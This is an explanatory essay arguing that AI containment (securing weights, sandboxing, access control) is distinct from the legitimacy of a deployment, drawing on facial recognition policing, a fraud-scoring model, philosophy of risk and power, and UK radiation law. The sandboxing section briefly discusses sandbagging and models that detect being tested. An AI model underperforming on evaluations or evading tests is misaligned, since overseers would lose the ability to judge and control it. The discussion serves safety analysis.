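# Why strong containment does not settle whether an AI deployment is legitimate

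## What containment and legitimacy mean

In AI safety, containment means the measures that keep a system, its weights or its effects within set bounds. Developers guard the weights, run models in closed environments and restrict who may use them. They cite these measures to explain why a deployment can go ahead. Legitimacy concerns whether it should go ahead. Engineers, lawyers and political theorists use both words differently.

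A police operation in Norwich, England, shows the difference between containment and legitimacy. On Sunday 22 March 2026, Norfolk Police ran two camera vans in the city centre for three and a half hours and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The cameras scanned more than 50,000 faces and made two matches, according to Rimmer (2026), in *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich*. The force deletes unmatched faces at once and the watchlist straight after the deployment. Norfolk and Suffolk Constabularies' *Privacy Notice* lets the forces keep images that set off an alert for up to 24 hours and the underlying CCTV footage for 31 days. The campaign group Big Brother Watch had objected five days before the deployment, on grounds other than leaked data. In its *Facial recognition to be used in Norwich for the first time* (2026), legal officer Jasleen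 Chaggar urged the force to abandon the plan, called the technology "more suited to authoritarian regimes than a democracy", and complained that no clear law governs it.

The containment question is whether the system and its effects will stay within the bounds set for them. In Norwich, that depends on deletion routines, retention periods and who can access the watchlist. The legitimacy question is whether this decision-maker should deploy the system at all, for this purpose and on these people. Chaggar was answering the legitimacy question, and so, in a different way, were critics of a British Transport Police pilot at London railway stations. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) recounts that the pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. If scanning a crowd catches nobody, the purpose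 is a weak reason for scanning it, even if the police delete the images promptly.

### Three forms of containment

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The American research organisation RAND explained in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief gets the product of the developer's whole investment in data, algorithms and computing, and can abuse it almost without restraint. The thief can run the model on other machines, where the developer's filters and usage rules no longer apply. Securing the weights therefore defends against an outsider who wants to steal the model, or an insider working for one.

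Security specialists grade this defence by the attacker it can withstand. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the RAND report, which the security company's chief executive co-wrote. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack, an estimate of which kinds of attacker could manage each, and five security levels to match. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at SL1 can fend off amateurs, one at SL3 can cope with cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and SL5 is for an organisation that a nation state has made its priority target. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, claim only that the posture they describe "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions.

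One way to check such a defence is penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate an attack to find weaknesses. If a developer passes at SL3, that is evidence that a crime syndicate using the routes the testers tried would fail to steal the weights. It does not show whether a determined intelligence service would also fail. Nor does the test cover the know-how behind the model, which is not stored in a single file that can be secured. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 further attack vectors for such knowledge, and some of this knowledge can leak in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The test also concerns only people who should not have the weights, so it does not assess what the rightful holder does with them.

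Sandboxing deals with a different threat, the system's own actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines it as restricting a system's ability to affect the outside world directly, for example by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. The need for sandboxing has grown with AI agents, which plan and act with little or no human oversight. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, includes confining agents to controlled environments "so mistakes stay contained". Confinement would also help against an agent that competently pursues something its developer did not want.

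Evaluators test a sandbox by putting the system inside and checking whether it, or a team steering it, can reach anything it should not. A pass shows that this system, with these tools and permissions, did not get out in these trials. It is weaker evidence if the system was not trying to get out. Bengio and colleagues use the word "sandbagging" for a model that performs below its real ability on an evaluation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists as a research priority evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, which suggests the problem remains unsolved. The word "directly" in the definition also matters, because a sandboxed system still produces outputs that people act on. A facial recognition system with no internet access can still get someone stopped in the street by sending an alert to an officer.

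Access control is the rules and technical checks that decide who may use a system and for what. It guards against customers who would misuse the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal on models whose weights are open to download, describes verified-access programmes that would give the riskiest models only to credentialed researchers, while the wider public experiments through more limited channels. It also cites an allegation that military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although Meta's licence forbade it. Once the weights are public, a licence prohibition gives little practical protection, so access control mostly works only where the weights are secure.

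Red teams test containment by deliberately searching for ways to misuse a system. They may pose as outsiders who should not have access, or as approved users trying to reach a forbidden function with prompts designed to bypass the safeguards. If they fail, the developer has evidence that the rules hold against the methods they tried. A red team cannot find out by attacking the rules whether they let in the right people for the right uses.

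All of these tests need a written bound precise enough for a system to fail it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI companies' safety policies, found that Anthropic's policy gave detailed containment requirements for its second safety level but mostly high-level outcomes and examples for its third, which covered the company's newest models at the time.

### Deployment includes use inside the company

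A contained model may already be deployed, because deployment is any use of a model for real work, including use by the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, when the tool exists but does no operational work. Developers routinely deploy models internally. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Anthropic also made substantial internal use of Claude Opus 4.7 before releasing it. Some models may never be released outside the organisation that developed them.

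Within a company, the three forms of containment can differ in strength. The weights may be very well secured while the model itself works under looser limits than any customer's version would. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read proprietary code, write to experimental code and launch training runs. An internal model can also affect people outside the company. In one of their examples, a company gives an internal model full access to its users' behaviour, emotional responses and social connections to tune the algorithms that hold their attention.

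The law has no single settled meaning of "deployment". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, examined over 20 legal texts and found that "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release in most of them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. A federal bill introduced the same year would apply enforcement only to external release. Opinions differ on whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Kwon and Casper think its provisions suggest that it does when a company puts a system into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems built solely for scientific research. Pistillo reviews the arguments on both sides, finds that exception complicated, and considers the question open.

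### Two senses of legitimacy

An actor has normative legitimacy when it has a good moral or legal claim to do what it is doing, even if nobody believes it does. It has sociological legitimacy when the people affected accept what it does as rightful, even if they are wrong.

The sociological sense of legitimacy has a long history, and Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies it to AI. Following David Beetham, Abiri treats legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. It is "about recognition, not metaphysical correctness". People look for rules they recognise, reasons they can follow and some way to challenge a decision. Abiri's main example is social media. The platforms made it far easier to speak and to organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the conditions of online visibility.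 Some platforms responded by borrowing the forms of public institutions. Meta's Oversight Board, like a court, hears disputes about content and issues reasoned opinions. Abiri thinks such procedures can help to legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not its holding that power.

The two senses of legitimacy require different evidence. A survey showing that most shoppers in Norwich welcome the camera vans would be good evidence of sociological legitimacy, but it would not establish whether the shopper who minded had a sound complaint. A police force may also have an excellent claim to act and still face a hostile public. Someone who calls a deployment "illegitimate" may mean it in either sense, and it is usually worth finding out which before arguing back.

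### Legality, safety and alignment

Legality is conformity with the law in force. A month after the Norwich deployment, two High Court judges ruled in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) on the facial recognition policy of a different force, London's Metropolitan Police. The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they could use the cameras. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the rules for such an interference with rights to be accessible and foreseeable and to guard against arbitrary decisions. The judges held that the policy met this standard. It confines the cameras to three kinds of situation (crime or missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and specific intelligence about where a wanted person will be), sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior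 authorisation.

The ruling answers a limited question. The claimants did not argue that facial recognition is unlawful in principle, and they did not challenge the policy's proportionality, that is, whether the interference with people's rights serves a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than good. The judges stressed that they were not concerned with the technology's merits as a policing tool. The ruling also may not be final, since *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that an appeal would follow. The government has promised legislation to make clear when the police's use of such technology "can be justified", according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, wants the law to prohibit most uses.

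Legality bears on legitimacy because a legal claim is one kind of good claim. But a law can be bad or fail to cover a new practice, and then the law alone is not enough to decide whether the practice is rightful.

Bengio and colleagues define safety as being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Containment helps make a system safe but is not enough, because a system can do harm without leaving its bounds. In February 2024, for example, the police system matched Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the London case, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Nobody had stolen any data or broken into anything. His complaint is at least partly about safety, since a more accurate system would have spared him. The other claimant, Silkie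 Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, feared that cameras at demonstrations would discourage people from attending, a problem that better accuracy would not obviously solve.

In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers or users gave it. Some definitions are much wider, such as that of Bengio and colleagues, who describe misalignment as a tendency to act against the intentions, values or norms of humans, who may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. On the widest reading, an aligned system would already respect much of what people debate as legitimacy. The narrow sense keeps alignment and legitimacy separate, because a system can faithfully pursue an aim that nobody had the right to set. Abiri frames legitimacy as the question of by what right someone sets and enforces the objectives, and Yao (2026), in *When AI Does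 the Work, What Is Learning For?*, draws a similar boundary by imagining an AI that executes every task flawlessly.

Engineers draw a similar distinction. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Validation goes beyond conformity to a specification because it involves checking that a system meets the needs of its user, its developer or society. It still leaves open whose needs should count when they conflict, and who gets to decide.

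### Three ways of giving approval

Institutions have several established ways of deciding whether an activity may proceed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and usually written by the developer, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An ethics committee reviews a proposed project, normally before it starts, and judges whether its aims and its treatment of the people involved are acceptable. A statutory permission is an authorisation the law requires before an activity may begin, such as the airworthiness certificates and drug approvals that *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) presents as models for AI.

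## The philosophical arguments for and against separating the two questions

The argument for keeping containment and legitimacy apart has four premises:

1. Containment lowers the chance that a system, its weights or its effects will go outside the bounds that someone has set for them.
2. Some objections to a deployment concern what happens inside those bounds: the intended effects, the purpose, the lack of consent, the distribution of benefits and burdens, or who holds the power.
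3. Making a system less likely to cross a bound does not answer an objection to what it does inside the bound.
4. In some deployments, at least one of these objections is serious enough to make the deployment wrong.

If all four are true, evidence of containment alone cannot show that a deployment should go ahead. This does not imply that contained deployments are usually wrong. Containment can still settle the question when nobody has a good objection to what a system does inside its bounds, because the only remaining danger is that it escapes them.

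A developer could try to get around the argument by making "no unfair decisions" one of the system's bounds. But someone would then have to decide which decisions are unfair, and that raises the question of legitimacy again.

The premise about crossing bounds also needs qualifying, because containment can indirectly affect other objections. A patient might agree to share medical records only if the hospital can keep them secret. Better security could then make the patient willing to consent, although someone would still have to ask.

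### A fraud-scoring model

Suppose a government benefits agency uses a model once a year to score 1,000,000 people for signs of fraud. When the model flags someone, the agency freezes that person's payments until an official has looked at the case. At first, the whole file of scores has a 5% chance of leaking each year. The agency then moves the model to a much better protected system, which cuts the chance to 0.1%. The model's false-positive rate, the share of honest people it flags, is 2%. If nearly everyone it scores is honest, it wrongly flags about 20,000 people a year.

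| | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak each year | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average number of people exposed each year | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one leak in ten years | 40% | 1% |
| Honest people wrongly flagged each year | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The agency has made the leak fifty times less likely, which is a real achievement, but this does not help the 20,000 people the model flags. Even perfect security would not help them, because the model flags them while running exactly where the agency deployed it.

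The average false-positive rate can also hide who is wrongly flagged. If 200,000 of the million people live in poor districts, where the rate is 6%, and the rate for the other 800,000 is 1%, the model wrongly flags 12,000 people in the poor districts and 8,000 elsewhere. The overall rate is still 2%.

Better engineering could reduce these errors, but some complaints would remain even if the model made none. A claimant might say that the agency has a right to investigate people it suspects but not to screen everybody, or that nobody on benefits is in a position to refuse.

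### Imposing risk without consent

The agency imposes the risk of a leak on people who did not ask for it. Professional risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity, and they accept the risk if the total benefits are greater. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that this calculation ignores who bears the risk and who benefits.

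In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the manager sends the repairman and 10 if the manager releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman, because it may be unfair to expose one individual to so much danger.

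Hansson therefore starts from a presumption that each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others, and looks for the conditions that override it. One candidate is that the person at risk must get a greater benefit from that same risk. This would rule out road traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's driving. Letting people exchange risks of the same kind, so that you may drive near me if I may drive near you, would permit cars but not factories, whose neighbours may never use what they make. Counting the whole social system of risks and benefits would permit factories, but it would also permit a society in which a protected upper class gains hugely from other people's dangerous work while the workers gain only slightly overall. Hansson concludes that the risk must belong to a system of risk-taking that is equitable and also works to the advantage of the person at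 risk.

The benefits agency's security helps it meet this standard. An honest claimant is much more likely to come out ahead when the chance of a leak is 0.1%. But the agency must also show that the arrangement is fair to claimants, and it may struggle to do so if the government scores people on benefits but makes no similar effort to find tax evaders.

Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing Risk*, likewise holds that the risks of modern life call for moral assessment because people impose most of them on other people. He goes further in an article that Anthony Sebok reviewed on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, arguing that a risk can reduce someone's autonomy even if it never causes harm and the person never hears of it. It does so by taking away options, much as traps laid where someone might walk do. Sebok is unconvinced that a risk "limits" anyone's options in more than a metaphorical sense.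 If Sebok is right, it is hard to say what claimants lost in a year when the file did not leak. The dispute does not affect the case of the 20,000 people whose payments were frozen, because they were actually harmed.

A right against risk faces a more general difficulty. Almost everything we do puts somebody at some risk, so such a right would seem to forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions, counting only risks above some threshold as violations and permitting the infringement but requiring compensation. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the objection looks fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Hansson accepts a version of this worry, saying that requiring everyone's actual consent would create "a society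 of stalemates", in which you could veto my car and I could veto your coal fire.

So the consent argument is much stronger as a demand for fair terms than as a veto. If a deployment affects outsiders only by exposing them to a tiny chance of a leak, and they share fairly in its benefits, good security may be all they can reasonably ask for.

### The right to hold power over others

Objections about power would remain even if an AI deployment posed no risk. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect their interests, options, beliefs and desires when they cannot do the same to you. Lazar argues that any such power raises presumptive objections because it can reduce people's freedom, set some citizens above others, and take shared decisions out of the public's hands. Good results may outweigh these objections, but to resolve them, the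 right people must also exercise the power in the right way.

Lazar illustrates this with Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. Linking the apps to human contact tracers promised better results, but it could have created a central database of who had been near whom. The apps needed a Bluetooth protocol from Apple and Google to work properly, and the companies adopted a decentralised one that could not support the human tracers. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance between privacy and public health. He objects that the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. The companies' design was arguably better for containment, since there was no central database to steal, but his objection still applies.

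Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use a more everyday example. Suppose you are an excellent investor, and your friend spends impulsively and likes risky bets. You would manage your friend's money better than your friend does, and you would do it fairly and with good intentions, but that does not entitle you to take it over. Stone and Mittelstadt think the firms and agencies behind automated decisions likewise do not gain the right to make those decisions by being good at them. Fairness and accuracy concern how someone uses power, so proof that a system is fair and accurate does not explain why the people behind it should have that power.

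They assume that existing legitimate powers need no fresh approval, so an insurer pricing premiums, a lender setting terms or an employer screening applicants may already have all the authority it needs. Their argument concerns only new relations of power, which arise when automation brings in a new decision-maker or changes what an existing one can do. For example, COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, gave its developer Northpointe an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state.

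The benefits agency could have the same problem. Suppose a law plainly allows the agency to investigate fraud, but a contractor chooses the score at which the model flags someone. If the contractor lowers that score and the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 3%, another 10,000 honest people have their payments frozen. The contractor is unelected, and the claimants have probably never heard of it.

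Stone and Mittelstadt report that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich sees no need for new approval, because institutions use AI in systems that were already coercive and AI does not make them more pervasively so. They reply that a relation is new whenever the parties or the kind of power has changed. Their reply seems right about the contractor but is less convincing about an agency that replaces a paper checklist with software applying the same rules.

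Consent can rarely give an agency the authority it lacks, because it must be informed and voluntary, and few benefit claimants can walk away. An opt-out may not help much because, as Yao points out, refusal means little if it brings delay, worse service or suspicion. Stone and Mittelstadt also consider public reason, the idea that power needs a justification no reasonable person would reject. They doubt that it can settle detailed questions such as how many false positives to accept to avoid a false negative. They put more hope in democratic authorisation, in which legislators and regulators set the limits and leave the technical decisions to experts. Parliaments already do this for insurance, authorising companies to trade without setting each premium.

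Abiri's case for the separation concerns only sociological legitimacy. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. People who cannot find out why a system decided against them will tend to experience even a correct decision as arbitrary. He recommends sending people short letters that explain the reasons in plain language, and giving them a predictable way to get a second look. Finding out how often people resist such decisions would require surveys.

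Containment can even strengthen an objection about power. Lazar holds that power is more worrying, other things equal, when it is more concentrated. Securing a model's weights and restricting who may use it leaves fewer people in control of what it does. These restrictions may be well justified if the model is dangerous, but the few who control it then need a stronger justification for why it should be them.

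### Possible wrongs to the confined system

The arguments so far concern people, but another concerns the system itself, and here confinement may be part of the wrong. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers train her in a high-security laboratory and must test her in a secure virtual environment. The usual safety techniques include confinement, surveillance and changing a system's goals, and it is easy to see why someone would object to using them on a person. Bradley and Saad do not say that ethical alignment is impossible, but they conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems that merit moral consideration, and that developers should delay until they have resolved the ethical problems.

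Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a more extreme possibility. An AI trying to understand human psychology might run a vast number of simulations of people, detailed enough to be conscious, and delete them once they were no longer useful. All of this could happen without anything leaving the computer. If the simulated people mattered morally, even excellent containment would hide the wrong done to them without preventing it.

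According to the summary in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) argue that safety researchers often recommend practices that would be ethically fraught if models had interests. Many standard evaluations, for example, deceive the model about its situation. *AI Welfare Risks* extends the concern to reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour, but describes the tension with safety as only partial.

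How much weight this deserves depends on whether the system has interests. MINT Research's *AI Welfare* reports forecasts that put the probability of conscious AI at 4.5% or more for 2025 and at 50% by 2050. Bradley and Saad think a non-negligible probability of having interests is enough to merit moral consideration, and 4.5% is not obviously negligible. But the forecasts are about whether any conscious AI exists, so they are weak evidence about a particular model. A program that scores benefit claims is a very poor candidate for consciousness, though a working emulation of a human brain would be an excellent one.

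Safety and welfare may also conflict less than this suggests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* argues that welfare-like states, if AI systems have them, will affect behaviour, so safety researchers have a reason to study them whatever their moral status. Some respondents in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, expect the two aims to clash, while others suggest that giving AI systems contract, property and tort rights could serve both. Even if confinement wrongs a system, it may be justified. We quarantine people with dangerous infections, but we think we owe them decent conditions and a reason for confining them.

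### The harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He gave no weight to mere disgust or disapproval, which is all that many objections to AI projects amount to. He did count a definite risk of damage to others as a reason to intervene, but containment reduces that risk. By this reasoning, if a laboratory runs a strange or distasteful experiment and nothing harmful gets out, no one has grounds to complain.

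For some deployments, the answer is nobody. A hobbyist may run a model at home to write poetry, and a company may use one to search for errors in its own code. A laboratory may test a system on invented data with informed staff who have agreed to take part. Other people may think these projects pointless, but that does not entitle them to stop the work. If the only danger was escape, and the laboratory has dealt with it, the argument from harm no longer applies. The one exception would be a system that could itself be harmed, since it might then count as one of the "others".

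Mill's principle helps the benefits agency much less. The model's scores leave the computer by design, and officials act on them. The 20,000 people with frozen payments have been harmed in the ordinary sense, so the principle counts in favour of interference. And because Mill was protecting individuals from the state and from social pressure, a government department cannot easily use his argument to defend its power over them.

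The friend with the badly managed money is a harder case for Mill's followers. If you secretly took over the account and doubled its value, your friend would be richer but still have a complaint. They could say that losing control of your own money is itself a harm. But "harm" would then include being subject to someone else's unauthorised decisions, so proving that nothing harmful escaped containment would require settling who was entitled to decide.

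The principle concerns when others may stop you, so a deployment can be a bad idea even if no one has the right to forbid it.

### The liberty to innovate

A developer might concede all this and still object to a separate test of purpose. In a free society, people normally don't have to justify a new activity before they start; whoever wants to forbid it has to give reasons. Inventors often cannot say what their inventions will be for, and a committee that demands a good purpose in advance will tend to approve purposes it already understands. The delay would also favor large companies, since small ones often cannot afford to wait for the committee's decision.

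The people who lose from a refusal or a delay are also hard to see. Suppose a hospital model would prevent 200 deaths a year, and a review of its purpose takes six months. If the model was fine all along, the review has cost 100 lives. If reviewers look at twenty such models and rightly stop one, the other nineteen delays have cost 1,900 lives, so the one they stopped had better have been very dangerous. (A developer may add that a less careful rival would build the system anyway, but that is a separate argument.)

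This reasoning has influenced regulation. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) writes that risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers believed that too many rules were burdening industry. Its supporters want regulators to concentrate on serious risks and leave low-risk AI alone. Fry objects that whoever sorts systems by risk has to decide whose interests count, and that some technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm. "Low risk" may then mean only that nobody has looked, or that the people at risk had no say in the classification.

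Even so, the liberty argument is a good one for most consumer products, such as games, translation apps and writing assistants. People choose them, can stop using them and mostly bear the consequences themselves. A company selling such a product should have to keep its customers' data secure, but it should not have to persuade a panel that the product is needed.

The presumption fails where the deployment uses power over people who cannot leave. In the fraud case, the claimants' liberty is at stake, and the burden of justification falls on the agency. The presumption is also weak where a mistake would be irreversible, because nobody can then try the system and withdraw it if it goes wrong.

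The hospital example is an objection to slow review rather than to separating the two questions. Someone can think that purpose and security are separate questions and still believe that, for most deployments, a separate committee would do more harm than good. The developer could answer both questions in an afternoon, or a legislature could answer the purpose question once for a whole class of products.

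### Judging power by its results

Instrumentalists deny that who should hold power is a separate question. As Stone and Mittelstadt describe this view, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Richard Arneson, who defended a purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy in 2003. The view is appealing because it seems perverse to choose an arrangement that leaves people worse off just because the right person is in charge of it.

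An instrumentalist would put figures on the benefits model. Suppose it recovers £12 million a year, and a wrongful freeze costs an honest claimant £500 in late rent and borrowing. The 20,000 wrongful freezes then cost £10 million. Suppose also that a leak would cost each of the 1,000,000 people £100. With weak security, a 5% yearly chance of a leak has an expected cost of £5 million, while strong security cuts the chance to 0.1% and the expected cost to £100,000. The model therefore does £3 million more harm than good each year with weak security, and £1.9 million more good than harm with strong security, leaving aside what the security costs.

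So on this view better containment can decide whether a deployment is legitimate, but only because the sum already includes the figures for everything else. If each wrongful freeze cost £700 instead, the freezes would come to £14 million, and no level of security could make the model worthwhile.

The comparison with alternatives is also demanding. Suppose officials could check each flag before freezing any payments, at a cost of £1 million a year, and this halved the harm from wrongful freezes. The net benefit would rise from £1.9 million to £5.9 million. The unchecked version would then fail the instrumentalist's test, however well the agency protected it. Instrumentalism therefore gives little support to the view that containment is enough, because it drops the separate question of who should decide but holds the decision-maker responsible for every effect.

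The example of your friend's finances is meant to show that results are not all that matters. An instrumentalist can reply that the rule against taking over other people's money has good results, because most people who think they know better are wrong. This explains many of our intuitions but perhaps not all, since your friend's complaint does not seem to depend on how other people's interventions turn out.

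Stone and Mittelstadt's second example is the enforcement of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. The regime had no right to rule, yet it was right that someone enforced those laws. They conclude that good ends can make the use of illegitimate power permissible without making the power legitimate. An instrumentalist may ask what difference the remaining illegitimacy makes if the act was permissible. In practice, it affects what should happen next. A government might rightly use an unauthorised system in an emergency and still have a duty to seek authority for it, or hand it over, afterwards.

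Instrumentalism is most persuasive when time is short, everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, and the alternatives are clearly worse, as with a flood warning system. Instrumentalism is weaker when people disagree about which results are good. The calculation for the benefits model counts £500 lost by a poor claimant as equal to £500 recovered by the treasury, which many reasonable people would reject. Someone has to choose how to weigh the two, so the question of who should decide remains.

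### Where containment is necessary and where it is enough

Where a model's escape would do grave harm, deploying it is legitimate only if containment is adequate, even if the deployment has a good purpose and proper authority. If an elected government with full public support used a model that could help design dangerous viruses, and the weights were easy to steal, it would unfairly expose outsiders to serious danger. The same applies on a smaller scale to the benefits agency. A 40% chance of exposing a million people within ten years would be a strong reason to stop, even if the model never flagged an honest claimant.

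Containment is sufficient when the fear of escape is the only serious objection. Suppose a public laboratory has the legal authority to test that same virus-design model. It works offline, its staff have volunteered, it uses no personal data, and there is no good reason to think the model has interests of its own. Everyone agrees that the tests are worth doing. If an opponent's only remaining worry is that the model might get out, the tests should go ahead once the laboratory shows that its locks, networks and protections against insider theft are good enough. If the laboratory later wants to use the model to design treatments, or to publish what it found, the opponent may have new objections that containment does not address.

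## Radiation law: approving a purpose and approving its protections

For decades, radiation law has required two separate decisions. Officials first decide whether a use of radiation is worth having, and then how well its operator must protect people from it. The comparison with AI is useful partly because radiation has an agreed unit of exposure, the millisievert (mSv), and AI does not. Radiation is probably the hazard best suited to regulation by a numerical limit alone, yet lawmakers added a test of purpose.

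### The three principles

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the expert body whose recommendations underlie most national rules, bases its system on three principles. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Optimisation means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Britain has a similar rule, known as ALARP. Dose limits cap the total that one person may receive from regulated sources, at 1 mSv a year for a member of the public. The average person in Britain receives about 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, much of it natural.

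Justification alone can fail to protect people, because a very beneficial activity can pass the test even when its operator runs it carelessly. Suppose a hospital scanner saves 100 lives a year but has a fault that causes five cancer deaths, which a cheap repair would prevent. The scanner still does far more good than harm, so it passes the test. The ICRP requires only a positive net benefit because it thinks finding the best of all the alternatives is beyond the job of radiation authorities.

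Optimisation alone is not enough, because people can optimise something pointless. In the middle of the last century, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. A shopkeeper could have fitted excellent shielding and kept each exposure short, but the machine would still have irradiated children for a sales gimmick. Optimisation can also be unfair. If 100 workers receive 2 mSv each, the total is 200 mSv. Giving the whole job to five workers who receive 30 mSv each cuts the total to 150 mSv, but those five bear all the risk. Dose limits would forbid this, since the usual limit for workers is 20 mSv a year.

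But if dose limits were the only rule, an operator could expose the public to 0.9 mSv a year for no reason. Limits also don't apply to patients, because a cap could deny them treatment they need. A cancer patient's protection therefore depends on the other two principles.

Optimisation and dose limits play roughly the same role as containment. Justification addresses only part of the legitimacy question, because it compares benefits with harms, much as an instrumentalist would. An activity could be justified in this sense even if the people exposed had never agreed to it, or if the wrong person had made the decision.

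### How the British procedure works

Britain made the first principle a legal procedure in *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. Nobody may carry out a new "class or type of practice" involving radiation until the government has found it justified. Roughly, a practice is new if nobody was lawfully doing anything of that kind in the United Kingdom before 6 February 2018.

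Anyone may apply, though for reactors the applicant is often a trade body, the Nuclear Industry Association, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification*. A company must apply before it makes or imports a consumer product that uses radiation in a new way. Opponents can use the procedure too, because anyone may ask for a review of an existing practice when important new evidence appears about its effects or about another technology that does the same job.

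A minister in London or in one of the devolved governments makes the decision, and must first consult the safety, health, food and environmental regulators. The minister weighs the benefit to individuals or society against the "health detriment", which covers harm to workers as well as to the public. The UK government's official guidance, *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* (2019), also requires applicants to appraise the economic, social and environmental effects, the waste and the eventual decommissioning. Waste counts as part of the practice that produces it, so a developer cannot treat a reactor's spent fuel as a separate matter. Applicants do not have to compare their proposal with other ways of getting the same benefit, so a developer need not show that a reactor is better than a wind farm. The guidance says the weighing will usually be "subjective",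 since the benefits may be almost entirely economic and the detriments entirely radiological.

A minister may decide only if "functionally separate" from everyone concerned with promoting or using the practice. If the minister's department promotes it, a different minister must decide. An energy secretary who has promised new reactors would have an obvious motive to overestimate their benefits. Since 2020, the environment secretary has decided the applications for nuclear power.

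A recent case shows that this separation is weaker than independence. In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association applied for approval of a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce. The environment secretary approved it in the UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, citing large climate and economic benefits and "only a very limited potential health detriment". The environment secretary sits in the same cabinet as the energy secretary, and the decision relies heavily on the government's own energy policy. The department had expected to hold a second public consultation, on the proposed decision, but cancelled it because the evidence seemed so strong that another round "would not serve a useful purpose". The law did not require that consultation, but cancelling it made the minister less likely to discover any mistake about the strength of the evidence.

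According to the UK government guidance, justification is only the first stage, and the operator then needs a nuclear site licence, environmental permits and planning permission before it can switch on a reactor. This is partly because justification applies to a whole class of practice, so it cannot establish whether a particular company has enough shielding at a particular site. Justification also comes early, since the guidance advises developers to apply before they spend significant money, when much of the detailed design may not exist. During the Rolls-Royce consultation, a few people wanted the definition of the practice to specify the location, or whether the reactor would use river or sea water for cooling. The department refused because other regulators assess local impacts.

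The guidance also explains why one approval should not settle another. An environmental assessment and a justification decision may consider the same facts, but they serve different purposes and may weigh those facts differently.

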